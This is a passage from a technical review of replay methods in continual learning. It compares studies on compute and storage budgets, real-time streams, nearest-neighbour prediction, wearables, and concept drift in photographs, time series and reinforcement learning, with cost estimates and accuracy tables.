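The advice on what to store also depends on whether a class's appearance changes over time. The pictures that a network learns earliest are typical of how their class looked when they arrived. If a class began as kittens and now consists of adult cats, a memory that favors those pictures could keep the most typical kittens, and this would count as a success on a class-incremental benchmark.

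## Experiments that limit computation instead of storage

Most of these benchmarks limit how many examples a trainer may store, but not how much computation it may use. GDumb trains a network from scratch whenever someone wants predictions, and Buzzega and colleagues made 50 passes over each task on CIFAR-10. Limiting only storage makes sense if storage is the scarce resource, but Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* that computation is usually far more expensive, so a realistic test should limit the training steps and let the trainer store every example.

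### What storage and training cost

Their comparison uses Google Cloud prices: 2 cents to store a gigabyte for a month, and $3 an hour to rent an A100, a processor for training neural networks. They estimate that ImageNet-1K, with 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, takes up 33 GB, so storing it costs about 66 cents a month. Training a continual learning method on it for a million steps costs about $500. For CLEAR, a smaller set of dated photographs, training costs about $100. Storing CLEAR costs no more than 6 cents according to the paper, and 2 cents according to its supplement.

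Cloud prices have changed little since then. In September 2026 Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* still listed 2 cents per gigabyte, and in June Holori's *GCP a2-highgpu-1g Price* listed $3.67 an hour for an A100. At these rates, storing ImageNet-1K still costs 66 cents a month, and the same training run would cost about $610.

The price of drives has risen much more. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that demand from AI data centres has doubled the prices of both solid-state drives and hard drives. NetApp, which sells storage systems to companies, raised its hard-drive prices by up to 40%, according to *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026). *Precios de Google Cloud en 2026* (Blanco, 2026) found no general rise in Google's prices as of late September. Even if Google doubled its storage price, storing ImageNet-1K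 would cost only $1.32 a month.

Storage is charged monthly, while the $500 pays for a single long training run, so the gap between the two costs shrinks the longer the data is kept. Prabhu and colleagues used far less computation in their experiments. Training on the larger of their two streams cost about $35, and storing its 400 GB cost about $10 a month, so after four months the storage would have cost more than the training.

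An endless stream makes this worse. If it adds G gigabytes a month and the trainer deletes nothing, the storage bill in month n is

0.02 · G · n dollars

If a company collects 100 GB of new data a month and spends $50 a month on training, its storage bill exceeds its training bill after 25 months. Google Cloud also sells archive storage for about 0.12 cents per gigabyte a month, but it charges 5 cents for every gigabyte read, so archive storage is cheaper only if the trainer reads each example less than about once every three months. A company can therefore afford to keep far more than the few thousand examples of a typical benchmark, but it can't ignore the cost of keeping everything forever.

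### The same compute budget for every method

Prabhu and colleagues tested methods on two large streams, each divided into 20 periods. One begins with all of ImageNet-1K in memory and adds 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 new classes, either shuffled or class by class. The other, Continual Google Landmarks, has 580,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks in the order people uploaded them. The network had already trained on ImageNet-1K. In each period the trainer could take 400 steps on the first stream or 100 on the second, with 1,500 pictures in each batch. In the last period, this limit on computation let the trainer draw only about a quarter of the stored pictures.

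Methods that need more computation per step got fewer training steps. The researchers assumed that a forward pass, which computes the network's scores, takes half as much computation as a backward pass, which computes the gradient. If a forward pass is one unit, an ordinary training step takes three. Selection methods that need a lot of computation run three candidates through the network for every picture they train on. This adds three units and doubles the computation per step, so these methods got 200 steps instead of 400. Distillation, which needs one extra forward pass through an older copy of the network, got 267 steps.

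That last figure looks slightly too low. Under the same assumption a distillation step costs four units, which would allow 300 steps.

The experiments took over 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), and no specialised method consistently beat simple sampling from memory:

- Choosing pictures by clustering, high loss or uncertainty did worse than drawing them uniformly.
- The best distillation methods came close on the ImageNet streams, at 54.9% against 55.9% when the new pictures were shuffled and 64.0% against 64.9% when they came class by class. On the landmarks they reached only 26.4%, against 35.7%.
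- Corrections for the network's bias towards certain classes cost almost nothing, so they got the full number of steps, but none was reliably better.

The missing distillation steps could matter for the one-point gaps on ImageNet. They can hardly explain the nine-point gap on the landmarks, because distillation still finished 3.9 points behind when every method had four times the budget. With only 40 steps per period, it finished 11.4 points behind.

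The paper's abstract describes the winning baseline as uniform sampling, but in most comparisons the baseline drew equal numbers of examples from every class. Prabhu and colleagues switched to this rule after it beat uniform sampling by 2.5 points on the shuffled ImageNet stream. Equal shares per class were also the improvement that required the fewest resources in the small-memory tests by Shanbhag and colleagues.

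The specialised methods may still be useful to a trainer with little storage. Distillation, for example, preserves old behaviour when the old data is missing, but in this experiment all the old data was available. The experiment shows that a trainer who has the data but little computation should use that computation for ordinary training steps.

Uniform sampling from a complete history has a drawback that this test hardly measures. On the landmark stream the trainer draws 150,000 pictures per period, and the number stored grows by 29,000 each time. A picture from the first period can expect about

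(150,000 / 29,000) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) = 18.6

draws in total, while one from the last period can expect only 0.26. Most of the newest pictures therefore get no training at all before the final test. The test pictures come from the whole stream, so the loss on the newest ones makes little difference to the score. It would matter a great deal to a company that mainly needs predictions about what people are uploading today.

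A larger memory did help in experiments by Hess and colleagues, who also equalised the number of steps, but their computation budgets were much larger. A trainer who can make many passes over the data gains more from a varied memory than one who cannot finish a single pass.

### A stream that does not wait

Prabhu and colleagues paused the stream while each method used up its steps. A website that must classify every upload cannot pause the stream, because new pictures keep coming while the model trains. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested methods on a stream that moves at a fixed speed.

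The experiments used CLOC, a collection of 39 million dated photographs, and the model must predict which of 712 locations each one was taken in. At each step, 128 new photographs arrive. The model first predicts their locations, then sees the right answers and trains on these photographs together with 128 stored ones. New batches arrive exactly as fast as plain replay can train on them. A method that takes k times as much computation as plain replay finishes one update for every k steps of the stream, so it trains on 1/k of the new batches. Until each update finishes, the previous version of the model makes the predictions.

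The table gives each method's online accuracy with 40,000 memory slots.

| Method | What it adds to plain replay | Relative cost | New batches used | Online accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | Nothing | 1 | 100% | 20.3 |
| ACE | A different loss for new and stored examples | 1 | 100% | 19.4 |
| LwF | Distillation | 4/3 | 75% | 18.7 |
| RWalk | A penalty on changes to important weights | 2 | 50% | 16.1 |
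| PoLRS | Three copies of the network, to adjust the step length | 3 | 33% | 13.6 |
| MIR | A search for the examples that a step would damage most | 5/2 | 40% | 11.9 |
| GSS | A search for a varied set of examples to store | 6 | 17% | 9.1 |

Plain replay performed best, and methods that needed more computation generally did worse. They could have done worse because they trained on less new data or because their updates were no better. To separate these causes, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed plain replay down to match each method. It skipped as many new batches as that method did and used the time for extra steps on the batches it kept. Slowed replay did worse than ordinary replay but still beat every slower method, by up to 3.5 points. GSS scored 11 points below ordinary replay, so most of its loss came from the delay.

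A company could also buy more processors so that a slow method can keep up with the stream. Ghunaim and colleagues simulated this by slowing the stream until each method could train on all of it, and they gave plain replay extra training steps so that it used as much computation as the method it was compared with. Plain replay then beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17. RWalk beat plain replay without the extra steps, so it would have looked like an improvement in an experiment that ignored computation. With the extra steps, plain replay did much better than RWalk.

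More storage helped much less. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 slots raised plain replay from 18.1% to 20.3% and GSS from 8.0% to 9.1%, so GSS with 40,000 slots was still nine points below plain replay with 10,000.

This is strong evidence for frequent updates that use little computation, but weak evidence that old examples help. Plain replay stored recently seen photographs, and 40,000 of them are only about 0.1% of the stream. Online accuracy also measures the model only on what arrives next. All seven methods used stored photographs, so the comparison does not measure how much replay added. The set-up reveals every correct label immediately after the prediction, but in many real applications labels arrive late or never.

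### Predicting from stored features

When storage is plentiful but computation for training is limited, a model can also use its stored examples without training on them. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (Prabhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) does this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new picture the label of the most similar pictures it has stored.

A network pretrained on ImageNet-1K turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. A small second network, trained on an early part of the stream, shortens the list to 256 numbers. Neither network changes after that. For each new picture, the method finds the k closest stored lists and predicts their most common label. When the correct label arrives, the method stores it with the new picture's list, so the new example can influence the next prediction without a gradient step.

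Comparing a new list with tens of millions of stored ones would be slow, so the method links similar lists in a search index and follows the links towards the closest matches. This cuts about 30 million comparisons to a few hundred, with similar accuracy. The search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored examples. With 40 million examples, a search took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary 16-core processor, at most about as long as running the picture through the network.

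The features also take up much less space than the photographs. At four bytes per number, 256 numbers take about one kilobyte, so the features for all 39 million CLOC photographs would fill about 40 GB, not counting the index. The photographs themselves take roughly 4 terabytes, judging by the $83 that Prabhu and colleagues give for storing them at 2017 prices, down from about $350 million in 1987. Training a network on the stream with plain replay costs more than $2,000.

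They compared the method with plain replay and four of the other methods from the real-time test. These five conventional methods could use every past photograph but were limited to the computation of one ordinary replay update per batch. The nearest-neighbour method's online accuracy was 35 points higher on the landmark stream and 5 points higher on CLOC. Its accuracy on held-out pictures from the past, which measures retention, was 20 points higher on both. The conventional methods forgot almost everything about the older CLOC photographs, although they had access to all of them. Their online accuracy was about the same as with 40,000 slots in the test by Ghunaim and colleagues, so removing the storage limit hardly helped.

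The 35-point gain probably overstates how much better the nearest-neighbour method adapts. Photographs of one landmark often arrive together, and this method learned each label before the next photograph, while the others learned only after each batch of 64. On near-future accuracy, which reduces this effect, it still beat other methods that use fixed features by 5 to 10 points.

The stored features never go out of date because the network never changes, but the fixed network is also the method's main limitation. If its features leave out a detail that matters for a new class, storing more examples won't recover it. The features also needed some adjustment at the start. Without the small second network, online accuracy on the landmarks was over 30 points lower with the main feature extractor. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on good pretrained features and leave updating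 them to later work.

In the earlier compute-budget experiments, the results of training only the last layer also depended on the quality of the starting network. With a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K, this method ended 23.7 points below training the whole network, even when it ran for three times as many steps. With a network that had also trained on a billion Instagram pictures, the difference was 9.5 points.

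Prabhu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method always gives a stored picture its old label when the picture appears again. This helps as long as the label stays correct. In the newsletter example, however, the stored copies marked "junk" would keep determining the label until corrected copies made up most of the k nearest neighbours. The trainer can at least remove outdated entries without retraining the network, if there is a way to identify them.

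### Wearables and other small devices

Cloud prices matter less for a smartwatch, whose memory and battery capacity are fixed. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on data from body-worn motion sensors. The model must recognise activities such as walking or sitting while it learns from one person after another, each of whom moves differently.

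Their own method keeps no past data. It freezes a pretrained network and trains only the final classifier and a set of "gates", which turn each of the network's features up or down. They compared it with DER++, the form of replay that stores both labels and logits. DER++ stored 500 recordings of a few seconds each and trained the whole network. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over all the people in each dataset.

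| Dataset | Gates, no memory | Gates with replay | Whole network with replay | Joint training | Size of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 77.7 | 84.3 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 10.3 MB |
| DSA | 78.7 | 85.7 | 94.1 | 97.4 | 17.2 MB |
| UCI-HAR | 80.3 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 94.1 | 2.3 MB |
| RealWorld | 65.6 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 10.3 MB |

On PAMAP2, which has recordings of 12 activities by eight people, training the whole network with replay gave accuracy 12.4 points higher than using gates on a frozen network without replay. That difference reflects both replay and training more of the network. With the frozen network and gates, adding replay raised accuracy by 6.6 points. With the whole network trainable, accuracy was 56.7% without replay, and replay raised it by over 33 points. Replay therefore helps more when training can change the whole network, because freezing the network already prevents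 some of the forgetting.

Azghan and colleagues warn that the replay memory may be too large for a smartwatch or fitness band, but their measurements suggest that storing its 500 recordings is a minor obstacle compared with the computation. The network's 7.44 million weights take up about 30 MB at four bytes each, nearly three times the size of the 10.3 MB replay memory. Training the whole network on PAMAP2 needed 764 MB of peak working memory, against 561 MB with the gates, and each step took about 1.7 times as long. Combining gates with replay is a compromise, since it requires storing the recordings but keeps the lower working memory and shorter training steps.

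The study measured these resource demands but didn't give the methods equal compute budgets, so it doesn't show which would be most accurate for the same battery use. Azghan and colleagues consider replay's most serious drawback to be that the device must keep raw movement data, which can reveal a person's health and daily routine.

Each PAMAP2 recording lasts two seconds and overlaps the next by half, so a wearable sensor produces one per second. At 21.2 kilobytes each, storing them all would take about 1.8 GB a day and nearly 670 GB a year. Flash storage prices have also risen by an average of 124% since 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory cards and flash drives prices rocket 124%*. A wearable therefore needs a fixed memory budget and a storage policy, though a data centre might manage without them. But a budget of a few hundred recordings is enough to bring the model within about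 four points of joint training.

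## Experiments on data that drift

One objection to replay is that it helps a model retain what it has learned at the expense of adapting to change. Benchmarks whose old classes never change can't show whether this is true, so researchers have also tested replay on data that drift. Critics disagree about how far the objection applies.

### What the critics claim

Mitchell and colleagues, in their case against incremental classification, make a mild claim. They analyse a model that trains on new data while a penalty ties it to the past:

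L_new + λ · L_memory

The penalty L_memory grows as the model's predictions move away from those it made when it stored each example, and λ sets the penalty's strength. No single λ suits both the loads that Mitchell and colleagues' box-pushing robot now rarely encounters and those that have become common. They want the model to be free to drop early predictions that were poor because it lacked data. This argument applies to methods that replay old predictions, such as Dark Experience Replay. Plain replay stores correct labels, so it doesn't tie the model to its early mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues don't claim that it prevents adaptation.

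Cossu and colleagues, who want to join continual learning with research on data streams, write that replay "can sometimes be deleterious" under real drift, where the correct answer for a familiar input changes. Replay then preserves obsolete information, and old and new examples push the weights in incompatible directions, so training may never converge. Cossu and colleagues regard replay as an effective remedy for forgetting where earlier answers stay correct.

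Only Lanzillotta and colleagues state the fixed-dataset objection outright, and they direct it at retention-centred methods in general. Two other sources describe replay in similar terms but don't present this as a fault. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) defines replay as approximating and recovering old data distributions, and *Continual Learning* (2023) explains that reinforcement learning uses replay to make training data more like independent draws from one distribution.

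*Studying Generalization on Memory-Based Methods in Continual Learning* (2023) found that replay with enough memory matched joint training on test pictures that resembled the training data, but did worse on pictures from a different distribution. The paper suggests that replay concentrates on distributions already seen in training. But joint training did better on the shifted pictures even though its dataset is fixed, so the criticism is that replay imitates joint training incompletely. The experiment also tested generalisation to unfamiliar pictures, not learning from new data as they arrive.

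### Digits whose correct answers change

Cossu and colleagues tested their claim on two streams of handwritten digits. In the first, each of five stages introduces one new odd digit and one new even digit, and the model must always say whether a digit is odd or even. In the second, every stage shows all ten digits, but the question changes. The five questions are whether a digit is even, greater than 4, a multiple of three, a prime (counting 1), or between 2 and 5, and their order varies between runs. The correct answer for the same digit can therefore change between stages, since a 7 is not even but is greater than 4, and nothing in the image shows which question applies.

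A small network saw each digit once, in batches of ten new examples, and replay added ten stored examples to each batch from a memory of 500. The comparison included an adaptive random forest (a set of decision trees with built-in drift detectors), A-GEM, and a network with no protection against forgetting. The score is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance.

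Cossu and colleagues report K, the average score on all tasks seen so far, and B, the average change in the score on old tasks since the model learned them. With five tasks,

K − (2/3) · B

is exactly a weighted average of the scores that a method reached at the end of training on each task. The first task has the most weight (5/15) and the last has the least (1/15).

| Method | New digits, all tasks so far | New digits, task just learned | New questions, all tasks so far | New questions, task just learned |
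|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| A-GEM | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| No protection | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

Replay prevented nearly all forgetting when new digits arrived. By the end of each stage, the network with replay had learned the new pair as well as the unprotected network had. It learned a little more slowly, so its running score on incoming digits was slightly lower.

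When the questions changed, every method got a low average, but no method could have done well because the test required both the old and the new answers to the same picture. Scores on the task just learned are a fairer measure, and replay had the lowest, at 0.84 against 0.91 without protection. This probably understates the harm, because the first task makes up a third of the score and has no old examples to conflict with it. The experiment supports the criticism when there is real drift that isn't visible in the input, but gives it little support elsewhere.

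### A measure that rewarded forgetting

Some methods scored well on incoming photographs but poorly on past ones, and some researchers had inferred from this that adaptation and retention generally conflict. Hammoud and colleagues traced much of that pattern to online accuracy, the usual measure of adaptation. Their blind classifier scored about 50% on the landmark stream by repeating the last label. On CLOC, where a random guess is right about 2% of the time, it reached 17% by predicting the most common of the last ten labels.

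They then built a neural network that could exploit the same runs of labels. They trained only its last layer, and only on the newest examples. Its online accuracy on the landmarks was more than 30 points higher than the best existing method they tested. The table compares this network with two variations, giving accuracy in percent on the next examples to arrive and on held-out examples from the whole stream.

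| Training | Landmarks, next examples | Landmarks, past | CLOC, next examples | CLOC, past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest examples, last layer only | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Newest examples, whole network | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random sample of all past examples, whole network | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

Performance on the next examples alone is a poor test of whether to train on old photographs. It makes replaying them look like a serious mistake, but a network that recognises only 5% of past landmarks has learned very little about them.

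To remove the advantage of repeating labels, Hammoud and colleagues measured near-future accuracy, testing each model at the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance. That gap was 256 photographs ahead for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC. On the landmarks, the networks trained on the newest examples lost about 70 points, while those trained on random samples of the past hardly changed and scored much higher.

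Hammoud and colleagues also compared five methods that draw on the whole past. With ten updates per batch on the landmarks and five on CLOC, a form of replay that classifies by the angle between feature vectors did best, with near-future accuracy of 38% on the landmarks and 16% on CLOC. Its retention on the landmarks was 77%. With one update per batch, the nearest-neighbour method led on the landmarks with 29%, while plain replay and the angle-based version led on CLOC with about 13%. Methods with better retention generally did better on near-future examples.

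This is good evidence against the claim that remembering the past prevents adaptation. Its scope is limited, however, because a landmark keeps its name and roughly its appearance, so the old photographs remain valid. The new measure also disregards runs of the same label, which can be a distraction or a useful clue depending on what the model is for. If a visitor to a website uploads 20 photographs of the same cathedral, it is sensible for a model to predict that the 21st will show it too.

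### Known classes with a new appearance

The strongest evidence for the criticism comes from Ashrafee and colleagues, whose study appeared in its final form in 2026. They changed standard class-incremental tests so that old classes return alongside new ones, but with the pixels in their images rearranged. They chose rearrangement because it reduced accuracy the most, while blur and one kind of noise had little effect. Rearranging the pixels changes an image far more severely than, for example, replacing a kitten with an adult cat.

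Their remedy, Adaptive Memory Realignment, first checks whether each returning class has changed. A separate network, pretrained on ImageNet and then fixed, assigns probabilities p_1, p_2, … to the possible labels of a picture x. The entropy

H(x) = −Σ p_k · log p_k

is low when the network is confident and high when it is unsure. The method compares the entropies of the stored examples of a class with those of the incoming ones. If F(u) is the share of pictures with entropy of at most u, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is

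D = max over u of |F_stored(u) − F_incoming(u)|

For example, if 80% of the stored cats but only 30% of the incoming ones have an entropy below 1, D is at least 0.5. When D passes a threshold, the trainer replaces every stored example of that class with labelled examples of its new appearance. Other classes keep their stored examples.

A plain reservoir replaces outdated examples much more slowly. If a class changes after N examples and k more arrive, each stored example survives with probability N/(N + k). If the change comes after 20,000 examples, two-thirds of the outdated ones remain after 10,000 more. Ashrafee and colleagues make a similar point, but their formula assumes that every new example overwrites a slot, so it overstates how quickly a reservoir replaces its contents.

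They also analyse what the outdated examples do to training. Let G_old and G_new be the average gradients for the old and new appearance of a class, and α the share of its stored examples that the trainer has replaced. If new and stored examples have equal weight, the combined gradient is

(1 + α) · G_new + (1 − α) · G_old

If the two gradients are equally long and at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the combined gradient and G_new is 0.71 when no stored examples are replaced, 0.95 when half are, and 1 when all are. The analysis assumes that G_new is the correct direction, and therefore that the old appearance no longer matters.

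The next table gives the final average accuracy of plain replay, in percent. Full relearning retrains the model on a complete set of labelled examples of the changed classes.

| Dataset and memory | Changes | Plain replay, no drift | Plain replay, drift | Full relearning | Repaired memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 500 slots | 1 | 74.4 | 63.0 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 slots | 1 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
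| CIFAR-10, 5,000 slots | 1 | 66.2 | 47.6 | 75.3 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 slots | 2 | 66.2 | 36.1 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 slots | 4 | 22.9 | 11.0 | 22.1 | 24.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5,000 slots | 4 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 memory slots, two changes cut the accuracy of plain replay by 30 points, and repairing the memory recovered nearly all of that drop. Four more elaborate replay methods, including DER++, did not solve the problem of outdated examples. Their accuracy was 32% to 36% before the repair and 59% to 68% after it.

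The repair seems to do more than undo the drift. With 500 slots on CIFAR-10, the drift lowered plain replay's score by only 2 points, but the repaired memory scored almost 20 points higher. Part of the gain probably comes from fresh labelled examples of classes that the network was forgetting anyway. The scrambling may also make the test easier once the network has learned to recognize it, because a scrambled picture must belong to one of the older classes. The size of the improvement is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the outdated examples did.

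Ashrafee and colleagues observed that drift does more damage when the memory is larger, and suggest that a network with a small memory relies less on outdated features because it forgets more. On CIFAR-10, one change lowered accuracy by 19 points with 5,000 slots but only 2 with 500. However, the network with the smaller memory was much less accurate to begin with, and the one with the larger memory was still 15 points ahead after the change. More memory did lower the accuracy of one of the elaborate methods, Strong Experience Replay, which scored 12.3% with 500 slots and 11.0% with 5,000 on CIFAR-100 with four changes.

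The repair can also fail. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so a memory with 500 slots holds only two or three examples of each class by the end. In this setting, the repair lowered the accuracy of Strong Experience Replay from 10.7% to 7.3% after two changes. Ashrafee and colleagues recommend 5,000 slots for datasets of this size.

The method needs fewer labels than full relearning. When the first four classes of CIFAR-10 have changed, full relearning could use up to 20,000 labelled pictures, while refilling a 500-slot memory takes at most 500. But the detector compares stored and incoming pictures of the same class, so somebody must label some of the new pictures before the method can detect a change.

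### Eight years of real photographs

Ashrafee and colleagues also tested drift that occurs naturally, using photographs from the CLEAR collection. The models learned ten classes from pictures taken in about 2004 and 2005, and the returning classes then appeared in pictures from about 2012 to 2014. The memory could hold 1,000 examples. ER-ACE uses a different loss for new and stored examples, and CLS-ER adds two slowly changing copies of the network.

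| Method | No drift | Drift, no repair | Full relearning | Repaired memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 45.0 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.5 |
| ER-ACE | 50.9 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| CLS-ER | 47.4 | 46.5 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

Drift over time lowered each method's score by only about one point, roughly the variation between runs. Repairing the memory of plain replay raised its score by seven points, far more than drift had lowered it, so most of this gain must have another cause, such as additional examples. These results are much less damaging to replay than those with scrambled pictures. Photographs of everyday objects seem to remain useful training examples several years later.

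The change was also harder to detect. The entropy test detected only about half of the shifts. A test that compares the pictures' features directly detected nearly all of them, but such a sensitive detector can trigger the deletion of examples that were doing hardly any harm.

### Electricity prices and flight delays

Earlier conditions often return in a time series, with the time of day or the season. Du (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation*, tries to use this by replaying only stored examples that resemble the current one. The memory keeps the most recent part of the stream. For each new example, the trainer finds the stored examples with the closest features in the network's hidden layer and takes one step on

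ℓ(new example) + β · (average ℓ over the neighbours)

A more cautious version limits how old the neighbours can be, discards those that are not similar enough, and caps the total weight of the rest. Du tested both versions on three streams. The model had to predict whether the electricity price in New South Wales would be above or below its recent average, whether the total load of 370 electricity customers would rise, and whether a flight would be late. The table gives average accuracy in percent over each full stream.

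| Stream | No memory | Similar examples | Similar examples with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | 83.8 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Electricity load | 64.7 | 71.8 | 70.5 |
| Flight delays | 73.4 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

Replay helped most on the electricity load data, which has strong daily and seasonal patterns. The seven-point gain is uncertain because the network without memory had a standard deviation of 8 points over three runs. Replay more clearly improved stability, cutting that standard deviation to about 0.1 points. On the flight data, where the labels are noisy and the patterns weak, unrestricted replay did slight harm, and the limits removed most of it.

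The age limit made no difference to the price predictions, perhaps because the memory held only recent examples anyway. The experiment therefore supports replay of similar recent examples more than replay of the distant past. Training with unrestricted replay also took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. Du measures accuracy on the next example, the same measure that misled researchers on photograph streams. Du also doesn't compare the results with those of a model that just repeats recent labels.

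### Power forecasts that fit the past too well

He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026), in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, found a clearer case of good retention without good adaptation. They used weather forecasts and the time to predict 95 series of power generation and consumption in one region. The data cover about 23 months at 15-minute intervals. They trained a model on the first 104 days, let it update itself over the next 570, and then tested it on a final month.

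The replay methods could draw on all earlier data at each update. One sampled evenly from the whole past, another sampled only from the last few updates, and a third also used the last few updates but favoured the newest. Another method generated artificial versions of old examples. The alternatives to replay penalised changes to important weights and let old penalties fade. One of them also trained on some examples that the current model already predicted well. The table gives the average error, so lower is better.

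| Training after the first 104 days | Error on the 570 days of updates | Error in the test month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| Replay from the whole past | 0.086 | 0.159 |
| Replay from recent updates | 0.080 | 0.161 |
| Replay that favours the newest updates | 0.083 | 0.158 |
| Generated replay | 0.046 | 0.152 |
| Fading weight penalty | 0.116 | 0.140 |
| Fading weight penalty with familiar examples | 0.112 | 0.135 |
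| Joint training on everything before the test | 0.037 | 0.142 |

Every form of replay fitted the past better than the weight penalties did but predicted the test month worse. He and colleagues attribute this to a change in how power use depends on the weather. Their models also learned to compress and reconstruct the weather forecasts, whose patterns are more stable. On this task replay did far better, with an error of 0.053 in the test month, against 0.180 for the weight penalty.

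The figures only partly fit the criticism. Joint training had an error of 0.142, almost the same as the simple weight penalty's. If imitating a fixed dataset were the main problem, joint training should have done at least as badly as replay. Most of replay's disadvantage therefore came from falling short of joint training. Restricting replay to recent updates didn't help, which is surprising if outdated examples were to blame.

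A single test month is also limited evidence about future performance. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that best fitted the 570 days of updates, and this may have favoured retention over prediction. The differences between methods are small compared with those between the 95 series, though they could still be consistent across series.

### A permanent memory beside a recent one

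A trainer can also store old and recent examples separately and decide how many of each to replay. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (Hallak and Kem, 2026) does this for air-quality and weather forecasts at 12 stations in Beijing. Each station permanently stores a representative set of examples from an initial period and keeps its 300 most recent examples in a second memory. The model trains on current data and replayed examples, about 80% of which come from the permanent memory.

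The model trains only when its forecasts have deteriorated. Each station records its errors in the initial period and sets a threshold at

median + 1.4826 · MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes this distance comparable to a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. One error above the threshold isn't enough, since about one in six would exceed it even without drift. The alarm requires several in a row. Once a station raises it, all 12 train on their own data and send only their updated weights to a central server, which averages them.

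The two memories gave the best combined score for retention and current accuracy in all nine tests, which covered temperature, fine particles and wind speed at three forecast lengths. On average, the score was about 11.4% better than the strongest alternative's. One alternative was a single memory that deleted its oldest examples first and so eventually lost all examples from the initial period. Because the score combines retention with current accuracy, the result supports keeping both kinds of example but does not show that the permanent memory improved current forecasts.

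### When to discard the past

The best weight for old data depends on how much has changed. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a learner that estimates one number from n_o old readings and n_f fresh ones. Each reading has noise variance σ², and the true value has shifted by M since the old readings. If the old average has weight β and the fresh average 1 − β, the expected squared error is

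β² · (M² + σ²/n_o) + (1 − β)² · σ²/n_f

and the weight that minimises it is

β* = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

With 100 old readings, 5 fresh ones and σ² = 1, the old data should have 91% of the weight after a shift of 0.1, 17% after a shift of 1, and less than 1% after a shift of 5. A rule that always fills half of each batch from memory is therefore wrong for most shifts. The best weight for the old readings also falls as fresh ones accumulate.

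Deleting examples by age works only if the old examples are also the outdated ones. Yang and colleagues measure this by the probability that a randomly chosen outdated example is older than a randomly chosen valid one. This probability is 1 after a single permanent change, but close to 0.5 if two conditions alternate, which makes age almost useless for choosing what to delete.

One experiment used a simulated walking robot that learns to predict the effects of its movements. One version of the robot trained on its full history, another on only the newest 10,000 recorded steps, and a third on a more varied selection of steps kept over the long term. The table gives the average reward after each change, and higher is better.

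| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 steps | Varied long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors respond half as strongly, permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor fails permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor response alternates between normal and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Deleting stored examples worked better than keeping them when the motors weakened permanently, but not when the same weakening came and went. With no change, deletion lowered the score by about 200 points because the robot had less to learn from. Keeping the full history was also better for smaller permanent changes, and deletion began to help only when the motors lost between 40% and 50% of their response.

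The varied memory did at least as well as either alternative in all three changed conditions, so a trainer doesn't have to choose between keeping everything and keeping only the newest data. Giving less weight to examples that the model predicted badly didn't clearly help after the permanent changes. This is probably because a model trained on the old conditions still predicts outdated examples well and makes its largest errors on the new ones.

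### Matching the memory to the change

When new data add classes or conditions without contradicting earlier answers, old examples stay valid, so there is no need to delete them for accuracy. The landmark results show that even a trainer who cares most about performance on recent data should not rely on the newest examples alone.

A change in appearance needs more careful handling, because old pictures with correct labels can still train the model to use features that no longer matter. Replacing them makes sense if the old appearance will not return and the difference is large. If adult cats join the kittens instead of replacing them, Adaptive Memory Realignment could delete kitten pictures that the model still needs. Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also expect their detector to react late or erratically when the change is gradual.

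Old examples are most misleading when the correct answer changes but nothing in the input shows it. The trainer then has to correct or remove the affected labels. In the newsletter example, only the stored copies of that newsletter are affected, because the rest of the reader's junk mail is still correctly labelled. Deleting everything before a certain date would also remove many valid examples.

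Recency weighting is a cruder remedy for the same problem. It needs no drift detector and gradually reduces the influence of outdated examples, but it also reduces the influence of examples from rare and recurring conditions. Retrieving stored examples by similarity suits recurring conditions better, provided the features distinguish the conditions.

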